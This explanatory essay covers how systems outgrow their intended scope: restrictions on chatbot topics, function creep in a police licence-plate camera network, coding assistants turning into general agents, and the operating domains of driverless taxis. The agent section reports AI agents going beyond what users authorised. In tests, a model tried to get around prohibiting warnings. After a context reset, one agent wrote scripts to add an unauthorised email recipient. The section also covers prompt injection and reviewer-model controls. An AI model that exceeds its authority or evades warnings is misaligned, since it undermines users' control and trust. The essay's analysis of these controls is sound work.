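Because the guide never sees the prompt, it can approve an answer that seems on-topic only when read without the prompt. Emde and colleagues imagine someone asking a tax chatbot how often to shower. The answer "Once a year" might pass because it could also be about filing tax returns. Training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer ("You should shower...") would help.

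The guide also captures little meaning and may not distinguish a correct medical answer from its opposite. Some of the most costly chatbot mistakes are wrong answers on permitted subjects. CX Foundation recounts that Air Canada lost a small claims case after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that wasn't available. Discounts are within an airline chatbot's subject, so no domain restriction would have prevented this.

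### Checking the question first

Several methods from 2026 screen the customer's question before the model starts to answer, which saves computing power. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, look for the layer of the model where on-topic and off-topic questions are easiest to tell apart, and train a simple classifier on its activations. They then set the threshold for refusal using *m* new on-topic questions. If the company is willing to refuse a share *ε* of legitimate questions, the true probability of refusing one is at most

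*ε* + 1/(*m* + 1)

With *ε* at 5% and 999 questions, that is 5.1%. This guarantee protects legitimate customers but does not limit how many off-topic questions get through. Emde and colleagues' guarantee instead limits forbidden answers.

In tests on Llama 2, the classifier refused no legitimate questions in four of the five settings when set to catch 95% of off-topic ones. In the fifth, which allowed 38 kinds of banking question and excluded 39 others, it refused 18% of legitimate questions.

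In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) detect off-topic questions without needing off-topic examples. They break a model's activations into recognisable features, much as Rathi and Radford did to label medical words, and record which features tend to follow which from layer to layer on permitted questions. A question that produces an unusual sequence is probably off-topic. This worked well for broad subjects but much less well on a set of 150 very specific kinds of request, because many of them activated the same features.

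Another approach, *activation steering*, adjusts a model's activations while it runs to make refusal more likely. Lei and colleagues found that it did little for their text assistants. However, *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that a version for models that also accept images made them refuse out-of-scope questions while still answering permitted ones.

### When the business adds a topic

If a system prompt restricts a medical chatbot to its subject, the owner can extend it to insurance claims by adding a line. The help desk for a public archive of protein structures, described in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), is almost as easy to extend. In a quick first step, a language model checks each message against a list of permitted topics, such as data formats and validation reports, and turns away sales pitches and job applications. Adding a topic to the list takes a minute, though the new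 boundary still needs testing.

Fine-tuning and circuit breakers take more work, because the model may have learned to refuse insurance questions. The owner has to relabel those questions as permitted and retrain the model, perhaps with only a few hundred examples. Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that future legitimate questions resemble those used to set the threshold, so keeping it also requires new questions and a new threshold.

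Domain certification takes the most work. The owner has to retrain the guide on text about insurance, or it will reject good answers on the subject. This changes every *G*(*y*), so the owner must recompute the limits and probably choose a new *k*. The owner also has to revise the forbidden set, which may contain insurance answers that are now acceptable. Emde and colleagues suggest deciding what belongs in the set by asking whether anyone would want to extract the answer and whether it could do harm. Tax-fraud advice clearly belongs. Love poems are harmless, but the owner might include them to avoid paying to generate thousands of them.

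A guide that has learned about insurance will also give a higher probability to related text, such as general legal advice. If that text is still forbidden, the limit on it becomes weaker, and the owner has to accept this or lower *k* and refuse more legitimate answers. Under the proof, the owner could also extend the system with less training by keeping the old guide, training a second one on insurance, and averaging their probabilities. The limit for each answer would be the average of the two guides' limits. The owner would still have to recheck the forbidden set.

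So the certificate isn't stable when the owner adds uses, but it is stable under other kinds of growth. The limit doesn't depend on the general model's probabilities, so the owner could fine-tune that model, replace it with a much more capable one or connect it to a new database, and the same limit would hold without retraining the guide. It would hold even if fine-tuning had made the model broadly malicious, though only for the text that goes through the check. If the model could also issue refunds or send emails, those actions would need their own restriction.

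For ordinary chatbots, routine maintenance may be a bigger risk than a clever attack. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a faulty system update. Sierra attributed the Gap incident to a configuration mistake. Ian Jacobs, an analyst interviewed by CX Foundation, advises companies to build the restriction into the product and not just the prompt, and to keep testing it with strange requests after launch.

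## Licence plate readers whose data and uses multiplied

A licence plate reader is a roadside camera with image-recognition software that reads the number plate of a passing car and stores the text with the time and place. It has no extra abilities like those of a restaurant's chatbot, which can write code because its underlying language model learned to program. But many people want to know where a car has been, and the best-known American network of these cameras is now used for purposes very different from its original one.

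The network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. The Washington Post investigated it in August 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026). By then Flock had more than 120,000 cameras recording 20 billion plate scans a month.

### From one neighbourhood to a national network

In 2017 Garrett Langley, a recent engineering graduate, wanted to protect his Atlanta neighbourhood from a string of smash-and-grab thefts. His first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box.

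His company, Flock, soon began selling to a new kind of user, the police. It sent sales teams to city halls and police trade shows, and offered to lease cameras for about $3,000 each per year. Thousands of cities and police departments signed up. Homeowners' associations, apartment complexes and shopping centres did too, and could search their own local cameras.

Flock also let police departments share data with each other across city and state lines. Each department could decide whether to share, but once it did, officers in departments with access could search its camera data by plate number without a warrant.

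Later additions came from Flock's engineers. "Hot lists" alert officers whenever a camera detects a particular car, so police can track someone's current movements as well as past ones. A "vehicle fingerprint" lets officers who don't know the plate search for a car by its appearance, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. The company also added short video clips and a search tool that accepts descriptions in ordinary language. In a talk in April 2026, Langley said Flock had expanded into camera drones, police software and devices that detect sounds. Customers chose whether to buy these products.

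Using the network for immigration enforcement required no new product. In May 2025, journalists revealed that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how several cities found out what had happened to their data.

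- In Evanston, Illinois, outside police had made at least seven searches for ICE, although state law bans sharing such data with the agency. The city's police then cut off access from other states.
- In Richmond, Virginia, the police had agreed to share data with the federal agency responsible for firearms and explosives. They learned in June 2025 that it had been making immigration searches without telling them, and they ended the arrangement.
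- In Syracuse, New York, police around the country had searched the local data 4.4 million times. (A nationwide search presumably counts once for every city it covers, so few of these searches need have concerned anyone in Syracuse.)

In each city, one group of people agreed to the cameras and a different group chose the new use. A council member in Gig Harbor, Washington, learned that a neighbouring city belonged to 593 sharing networks, and could not see what would stop any data Gig Harbor shared with that city from going to all of them.

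Langley had acknowledged this possibility. Stanley quoted him in 2022 as saying that Flock would not be in a position to stop immigration searches where they were legal, and that customers had the tools to decide. Stanley replies that a town doesn't really have those tools once its data is available nationwide. The problem extends beyond Flock. In 2019 the same organisation reported that ICE was getting location data from a rival system, run by Motorola, partly by asking friendly local officers.

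Some new uses were much more mundane. School police in Buford, Georgia, logged more than 375 plate searches between January 2025 and March 2026, apparently to check whether pupils lived in the district. That figure comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as summarised by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The group also found searches connected with noise complaints and background checks on job applicants.

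### When an extension counts as function creep

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that writers often used the term "function creep" but rarely defined it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The *proper activity* is what the system is supposed to do. A change is *imperceptibly transformative* if each step looks like slightly more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. It is *contestable* because people who would have objected to the result never had an obvious moment to do so.

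The AI Now Institute gives the everyday example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later tracks their attendance or checks whether they wear face masks.

On this definition, adding a use isn't always function creep. If a city council debates drones and votes to buy them, the change is easy to see, even if it is a bad idea. Richmond's discovery fits the definition much better. The firearms agency already had access, and an immigration search looks like any other search, so the police noticed the new use only afterwards. Driverless taxi companies, by contrast, often need a permit before they extend their service, so someone has to make the decision openly.

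### The case for the cameras

Flock says its plate scans help officers investigate a million crimes a year. Langley says Flock helped police stop the abductor of an 11-year-old girl in Tennessee. He also says a police chief called plate readers as transformational for fighting crime as DNA. Missouri's director of public safety, Mark James, credits them with helping to catch violent criminals, recover stolen cars and find missing people.

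The figure of a million is the number of investigations in which the data helped in some way. It doesn't show how many crimes would otherwise have gone unsolved, which one would need to know to weigh the benefit. The benefit in a kidnapping is still easy to understand, and it depends on the features that worry critics. An abductor may drive into another state, and a witness may remember only a white van, so a network limited to one neighbourhood and to exact plate numbers would be much less help.

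Critics think the same breadth makes the data impossible to contain. Stanley argues that a city that records its residents' movements will struggle to keep others from using the records in ways it never intended. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina, told the Post that Flock avoids stricter oversight so as not to discourage police from joining, since every extra camera strengthens the network.

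### Officers who searched for their partners

Flock's contracts restrict police use of the system to "bona fide investigations" of crime, but some officers ignored the restriction.

Michael Steffman, a police chief in a small town near Atlanta, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. He texted Bakely about her trips to the shops and the doctor, and she had a mechanic search her car for trackers three times before he told her he was using Flock. In Wisconsin, police alleged in an affidavit that an officer used the system to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic.

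The Post found that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers over unauthorised searches. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock and the rest involved competing products. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those women's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week of publication, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, has continued to add new cases to its database. In one from August 2026, a lieutenant in South Carolina lost his job after allegedly running 62 unauthorised searches on his spouse and others.

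David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Forty-six cases would be about one for every 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. But these are only the known cases, and many departments do little to look for others. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the local police's search logs and found that officers had justified 85% of their searches with a single word, such as "drugs", and had tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case. The remaining searches were not necessarily improper, but a supervisor could not have told from the log which ones were.

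Langley points out that Flock's logs helped investigators catch the officers, which is true in several cases. A paper notebook of sightings would have left no such trail. But logging did not stop Steffman from running hundreds of searches over about 13 months, and he was the chief of the department that should have been checking the log. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a detective with misconduct after he was found to have misused Flock while investigating another officer for misusing it.

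### The recognition software stayed narrow

None of these new uses required the plate-reading software to learn anything new. It does the same thing, reading a plate, whether an officer is stalking someone or looking for a stolen car. The officer supplies the knowledge of whose car it is and why that matters. The software has no information about immigration law or marriages, and such information wouldn't help it read plates more accurately.

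Flock broadened some of its software. Recognising a bumper sticker takes more than reading a plate, and searching images by written description probably takes a fairly general model of what pictures show. But the company's engineers built those features deliberately. There is no sign that the plate reader became more general because it received more data or served more customers. One might fear such a change because, in some experiments, training a language model on one task changed its behaviour on others. The uses of AI agents, by contrast, have grown partly because the models inside them have become more general.

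This case does not weaken the argument that narrow systems are safer because they can't escape human control. A plate reader makes no plans and will not resist being switched off. The harm came from the people using it, and restricting the system's knowledge would not have hindered them. Its output was also narrow, with each record containing little more than a plate, a time and a place. One record reveals almost nothing, but thousands together can reveal where a person sleeps, works and sees a doctor. Adding cameras made this possible without changing what each one recorded.

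### Making misuse harder

Flock had long offered safeguards as optional settings. Langley said in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." From July 2025, a department could require its officers to enter a criminal case number with every search. From April 2026, it could turn on a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Only between a quarter and a third of agencies used this tool.

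On 13 August 2026, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced that it would make both safeguards compulsory. It also cut the default period for storing scans from 30 days to seven and promised to let departments limit sharing by type of investigation. A city could then allow searches of its data about violent crime but not immigration.

Five officers in Albany, Georgia, lost their jobs after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. But Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommends scepticism because the tool relies on AI instead of human experts. He thinks it shouldn't replace human audits until there is evidence that it works as described. Flock won't disclose what the tool looks for because it says that would help officers evade it. A case number helps only if someone checks it. According to the criminal complaint, the Wisconsin officer had labelled the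 searches for his girlfriend as "welfare" checks. Seven days is only the default, and a department can extend it to as long as a year with approval from an elected official or governing body.

Several states have gone further or are considering it. On 16 September, Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, signed an order that limits plate readers to "legitimate criminal justice and lifesaving purposes" (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers*, 2026). It forbids companies to sell Missouri's data and bans combining plate readers with facial recognition, which rules out one new use in advance. Two weeks later the state issued more detailed rules. Officers must state a legitimate purpose for each search, and departments must audit searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless they are needed for an active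 investigation (Lartey, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, 2026).

These rules are weaker than they sound. The governor's order covers state agencies and local police who receive state funding, but only encourages other local agencies to comply. The Missouri Department of Public Safety calls its document "best practices guidance". Kehoe wants the legislature to turn the restrictions into law, with serious penalties. A bill introduced earlier in the Missouri House of Representatives is more specific, naming forbidden uses that include immigration enforcement and general surveillance.

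Wyoming's proposal relies much less on officers' honesty. The draft that lawmakers considered in the autumn would forbid the cameras from capturing anything except the plate, so officers could not search by a car's appearance. It would also require deletion within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an active investigation or the car was breaking a law. State senator Chris Rothfuss said the aim was to prevent "casual access" to data that can track people's movements. *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (Hall, 2026) reported on 2 December that a select committee was sponsoring a bill to regulate the technology strictly.

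In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would limit storage to 10 days and require written approval before each search, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hawley and Sanders Introduce Separate Bills to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). The table shows roughly how many scans Flock's whole network would hold at any moment under each storage limit, based on 20 billion scans a month and excluding those that police keep for investigations.

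| Storage limit | Where it comes from | Scans held at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Missouri's rules and Flock's old default | 20 billion |
| 10 days | Hawley's bill | 6.7 billion |
| 7 days | Flock's new default | 4.7 billion |
| 3 minutes | Wyoming's draft | 1.4 million |

Early deletion is the most stable of these measures. It prevents even uses that nobody foresaw, because officers can't search records that no longer exist. Under a three-minute limit, Steffman could hardly have reconstructed where Bakely had been that day. The limit would also hinder some investigations, because police often learn of a crime hours after the car has gone.

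Deletion rules don't limit hot lists, though, because the software compares each plate with the list immediately, and a match could count as relevant to an investigation. Someone who wanted to add a use could then do so by adding plates to the list. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, raises this concern about existing lists. A state with strict deletion rules would still need rules about who may put a plate on a list and for what purpose.

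Written policies need more upkeep. Jim Sheehan, who helps write the policies that more than 500 New Jersey agencies follow, told the Post that he was helping revise the plate-reader standards for the third time since 2010. Thirteen states require police to audit searches, and at least eight have made misuse a crime. Elsewhere, the only penalty may be losing a job. Idaho's attorney general said he had no authority to prosecute a former sheriff who had searched for his wife's car, because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime there.

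### Courts and legislatures since October

In October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that a warrantless Flock search had violated a driver's constitutional rights. A deputy had run the search because the car had a California plate, and Hill threw out the evidence (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026). She called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" (Reason, *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights*, 2026).

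If other courts agreed, officers would need a warrant to search, as the Institute for Justice has proposed. Someone outside the police would then review the purpose before the search, whereas now a supervisor may read about it afterwards. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that officers usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a warrant could delay their response to a danger. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, and Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) considers other challenges unlikely to succeed.

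By November, members of Congress from both parties were backing at least nine bills on plate readers (The Atlanta Focal, 2026, *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras*). The most far-reaching, from Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the federal government from using the cameras and withhold federal funding from states that use them (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). Utah legislators are drafting a bill that would require police to publish their policies and audit searches four times a year (Huntsman, 2026, *Draft Legislation For Use Of License Plate Readers*). Proposed bills in Texas would instead give the cameras a firm basis in state law (Knighton, 2026, *Texas Bills Would Codify Flock Cameras in State Law*).

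Rules for the whole industry matter because a city can switch suppliers without changing much else. Some police departments have recently dropped Flock and signed with a competitor.

### Purpose limitation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses function creep through a rule called *purpose limitation*. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Most of the American rules list what police may not do with the data, whereas the European rule forbids any use incompatible with the original purpose, even one that nobody foresaw.

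Under Article 6(4), an organisation judging compatibility has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. A car park that records plates to charge for parking could probably use them to investigate a disputed bill, but selling drivers' movements to an insurer would be much harder to justify.

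There are three main exceptions. The law treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible with any original purpose, given suitable safeguards. The people concerned can consent to a new use. A national or EU law can authorise a new use if this is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including national security and the prosecution of crime. When the police process data to fight crime, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR. It contains a similar principle but lets police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. European law would therefore not automatically prevent police from using a scan collected for one investigation in another.

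A German case from the pandemic tested the principle. Restaurants used an app called Luca to record their guests so that health offices could warn them if another guest turned out to be infected. German infection law expressly prohibited any other use of the data, and the app encrypted it so that neither the restaurant nor the health office could read it alone.

In November 2021 a man in Mainz suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant. Police looking for witnesses asked the local health office to obtain the guests' details through the app. The office did so as though there had been an infection, and the restaurant released its part of the data. Investigators contacted 21 people. When journalists reported this in January 2022, the prosecutors admitted that there had been no legal basis for it, apologised and said they would not use the data further.

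The rule and the encryption failed to prevent the new use because everyone whose cooperation was needed agreed to help with what must have seemed a good cause. But the rule made the search plainly unlawful, and the authorities treated the search as a mistake to correct. Without such a rule, tracing witnesses might gradually have become one of the app's ordinary functions.

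## Coding assistants that became general agents

Unlike the plate-reading software, which stayed narrow as its uses multiplied, coding assistants were built on general language models from the start. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as a tool for programmers. Its model reads files on the user's computer, writes code, runs it, checks the result and decides what to do next.

Anthropic expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, but they also "quickly began using it for almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), which announced the product the company built in response. Cowork shares Claude Code's foundations but is easier for people who don't program. A user gives it a folder, and it can rename the files, turn screenshots into an expense spreadsheet, or draft a report from scattered notes. The user can also add *connectors*, which link it to outside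 information sources, and let it work in a web browser.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 for Mac users who paid at least $100 a month, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). Subscribers who paid $20 got it four days later, and business customers and Windows users got it within a month.

Cowork can see only the folders and connectors that the user selects, and it asks before taking significant actions. Anthropic warned that Cowork could still delete files if it misread an instruction. It also warned of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in web pages or other material the agent reads. Anthropic said these risks weren't new, but that many Cowork users might be encountering them for the first time. In the same announcement, it encouraged people to try things they didn't expect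 to work.

OpenAI's Codex developed in much the same way. It came out in April 2025 as a command-line program for software development. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* that Codex could operate the user's computer, work with more everyday apps, remember preferences and take on recurring jobs. Teams were already using it to follow conversations across Slack, Gmail and Notion, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In June, OpenAI added plugins for particular office roles.

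### How much of the work is not coding

By June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20% were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. These workers mostly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. *OpenAI says Codex use surges in Australian offices* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that non-technical tasks made up half of all Codex use in Australia.

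The two shares may differ partly because the first is a share of people and the second a share of use. A developer who also drafts memos with Codex still counts as a developer in the first. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, similarly labels each user by their most common kind of request, so the label doesn't reflect their less common ones. The study found that software work still took the largest share of Codex use in every group studied.

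The study also shows how quickly non-engineers can take up a coding assistant. In January 2026, OpenAI's own legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they generated with the company's AI tools, and within another month about 75%. At other organisations, the average legal worker who used OpenAI's products got only 1.9% of their AI-generated text from Codex.

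Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its employees have no usage limits. The spread to legal work therefore seems to have depended a good deal on people learning what the tool could already do. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, and an automated classifier sorted the requests in the study.

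Codex's uses have grown beyond coding, and it has also widened the jobs of OpenAI's business staff. OpenAI found that more than a quarter of what they did with Codex was engineering or coding.

### Why the step was short

Suppose someone asks a coding agent which of last year's expenses lack a receipt. The agent lists the files in a folder, reads the amounts, writes a short script to match them with a bank statement, and saves the result as a spreadsheet. It takes the same kinds of steps when it looks for a bug, so it needs no new tools. The general model inside it already has information about receipts.

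Willison had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He pointed out that a tool that can run code and type commands can do almost anything a computer can, provided the user knows how to ask. It lacked an interface for people who didn't know how to ask.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, similarly told Fortune (2026) in March that code can operate other software, for example to build a financial model from figures in separate documents. He thought coding agents could reach billions of people if OpenAI could *sandbox* them properly, which means running them in a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do limited damage.

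A coding agent therefore had broad knowledge and could produce a very wide range of outputs. Only its description was narrow, whereas the shop chatbots discussed earlier also had instructions to refuse other subjects.

### From a text box to an agent with its own computer

ChatGPT started with much less access than a coding agent. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, it could only read what the user typed and reply with text. OpenAI then added access step by step.

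| Date | Product | Access added | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | None beyond the user's text | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| March 2023 | Plugins | Web pages, other companies' services, a tool for running code | Gradual release; read-only browsing; code kept off the internet |
| October 2024 | Search | Current web results for all subscribers | Links to sources |
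| January 2025 | Operator | A browser in which it could click and type | Confirmation before purchases; user takes over to enter passwords |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | A virtual computer and connected accounts | Confirmation before high-impact actions; supervised email; no bank transfers |
| September 2026 | Dots | A permanent cloud computer and thousands of apps | New confirmation rules; a second model that reviews risky actions; monitoring |

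Read-only browsing effectively restricted an agent's outputs, since an agent that can't fill in a form can't buy anything. OpenAI dropped this restriction when it wanted to sell an agent that could make purchases. It instead had the agent ask the user to confirm, which is a weaker safeguard because the agent has to recognise when to ask. AARP, the American association for older people, recounts an early failure of this safeguard in February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler.

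ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a terminal for running commands and with connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI extended Operator's safeguards to cover the new access. As a precaution, it also treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The Decoder reported that the agent needed close supervision when sending email and blocked bank transfers by default. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the agent would refuse banking tasks "for now", which suggests the company saw this limit as temporary.

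PC Gamer reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned users not to give the agent more than "the minimum access required". OpenAI also advises users to enable only the apps needed for the current task and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

OpenAI announced dots on 29 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can message its user by text, email or Slack. Altman presented them as assistants that could schedule meetings, arrange travel, manage a budget and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Customers on more expensive plans got them first, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*.

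On 2 December, dots became available to everyone with a $20 subscription. Fortune reported that week that dots can now browse, send email and make purchases through connected accounts on their own initiative. They may still need permission for some steps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

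### When one job follows another

A Dot may do many jobs in a row for the same person, using the same files and accounts. Permission to read that person's medical letters to book an appointment doesn't extend to mentioning the letters in an email to their employer. OpenAI tested whether Dots would respect limits like this.

In one test, the permissions or scope changed partway through a task. Dots passed 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. In a harder test, they did a series of related jobs, and the limits often changed between jobs without anyone saying so. They had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

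OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the trials with five jobs between the first and the last for going beyond what the user had authorised, and 19.7% of the trials with ten jobs in between. If every job carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven jobs would grow to only about 14% over twelve. The risk per job may therefore rise as the series gets longer, but two settings are too few to establish this. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none caused a serious leak or loss.

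OpenAI sent Dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with ordinary ones, and none obtained private information or diverted a payment. Accidents were a bigger problem in these tests, because an agent trying to help lost track of which permission applied to which job.

### Asking again when the task changes

Wendi Soto's *When One Task Becomes Another* (O'Reilly Media, 23 November 2026) proposes a remedy for agents that keep a legitimate goal but get around obstacles in ways that exceed the authority they were given. For example, an agent updating a website might lack the password, find one in a colleague's notes and use it. It is still trying to update the website, but nobody gave it permission to use the colleague's account.

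Soto wants *external reauthorisation* whenever the task changes materially. The agent would have to stop, and the system around it would decide whether to permit the next action. The decision can't rest with the agent because its drive to finish the job creates the problem. She also separates failures in which one task grows out of another from failures to identify a task's limits, and thinks they need different controls.

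OpenAI's tests give the idea some support. When a warning prohibited an action, GPT-6 Astra, the model inside Dots, tried to get around the warning in 15% to 17% of trials. In tests with *auto-review*, where a separate model can block a command, Astra completed none of the prohibited actions. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the view that an outside check works better than an instruction. The perfect score on explicit changes of permission also suggests that Dots would make fewer mistakes if someone stated the new limits at the start of each job.

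Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, makes the narrower proposal of reloading an agent's task and its limits after a context reset, before the agent uses another tool. In such a reset, which may happen during a long task, software clears the agent's working text or replaces part of it with a summary. The agent can then lose track of what it was supposed to do and why it had permission. Zava cites an internal OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that turned to an unrelated malicious task after such a reset and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email, but never ran them.

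Either check needs a record of who authorised what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a framework for people to delegate authority to an agent in a form others can verify and audit.

### What the checks would cost

The main drawback is the time it takes people, which depends on how much work they delegate. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees in the top 1% averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day because they ran several agents at once. If each agent changed task once an hour and a person needed two minutes to understand and approve each change, the median employee would spend five minutes a day on approvals, and those in the top 1% would average well over two hours.

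The numbers of changes and minutes are invented, but the burden would grow as people delegate more work, which they are doing. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% of individual Codex users in May 2026 gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, up from 2.1% in December. An agent that reaches a new stage of such a task at midnight would have to wait until morning for approval. People who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

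Auto-review avoids most of this by having a second model decide. But OpenAI found that it was slightly worse at catching disallowed actions when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which is likely to happen when the task changes.

Somebody also has to define what counts as a material change. Software can easily detect a new account, a new recipient or a payment. It will have more trouble detecting a change of purpose when the tools stay the same, as when an agent that opened a staff spreadsheet to calculate holiday pay goes on to rank employees for redundancy. Searches that police ran on behalf of immigration agencies were hard to notice for the same reason.

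### Whether any restriction failed

Anthropic and OpenAI could fairly reply that all this is ordinary product design. Neither company promised to confine its coding assistant to code. They announced the new products openly, customers chose to use them, and many people find them useful. Koops's definition of function creep excludes changes that everyone can see.

The reply is right about the companies' conduct, so the history of coding assistants shows what happens to a narrow purpose when nothing enforces it, not how well a serious domain restriction would hold. Claude Code's users had moved beyond programming before Anthropic built anything for their other work, and the company then responded to that demand. A safety assessment that relied on the label "coding tool" would have been out of date within a year, even for someone who never installed Cowork.

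The safeguards that the companies did promise can still be tested for stability. GPT-6 Astra has reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical, so a Dot that rearranges volunteers' shifts runs on a model that could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI gave Dots the cyber safeguards it already used elsewhere. In both Codex and Dots, they blocked 92% of test requests for developing attacks. They also blocked 85% of another set of high-risk requests in Codex and 87.5% in Dots. That restriction kept working in a much broader product because it applies to a forbidden activity, whatever else the agent is doing. The rules on when to ask the user depend on the agent's everyday work, and OpenAI had to write new ones for Dots.

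## Driverless taxis and a domain of use widened by permit

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to widen what their agents could do, but a driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in a new area. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, has obtained that permission four times. Its taxis may now carry passengers across much of the state, though their only task is still driving.

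### What a car's domain includes

A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the conditions in which its engineers intend it to drive itself. The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) says the conditions can cover place, time of day, weather, traffic and road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. Another drives only within a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

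SAE also sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, can drive within its domain without a human driver. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its domain would have no limits.

Under University of York guidance, developers must show that the car drives safely inside its domain, and that it can detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping where a crash is unlikely. A driverless taxi has only the second option.

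Some limits on where and when a driverless taxi may operate are much easier to detect than others. A geographic boundary is easy, because the software can compare the car's position with a map and never plan a route across it. Fog is harder, because the sensors have to measure how thick it is and someone has to choose a threshold. A flooded road may look like a wet one until the car is in it.

Stopping can also cause problems for other road users. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis held up traffic by stopping at junctions where the lights had failed. San Diego's transit agency later cited the incident when it objected to Waymo's expansion, because a stopped taxi could block its buses and trolleys.

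### From a shaded map to most kinds of road

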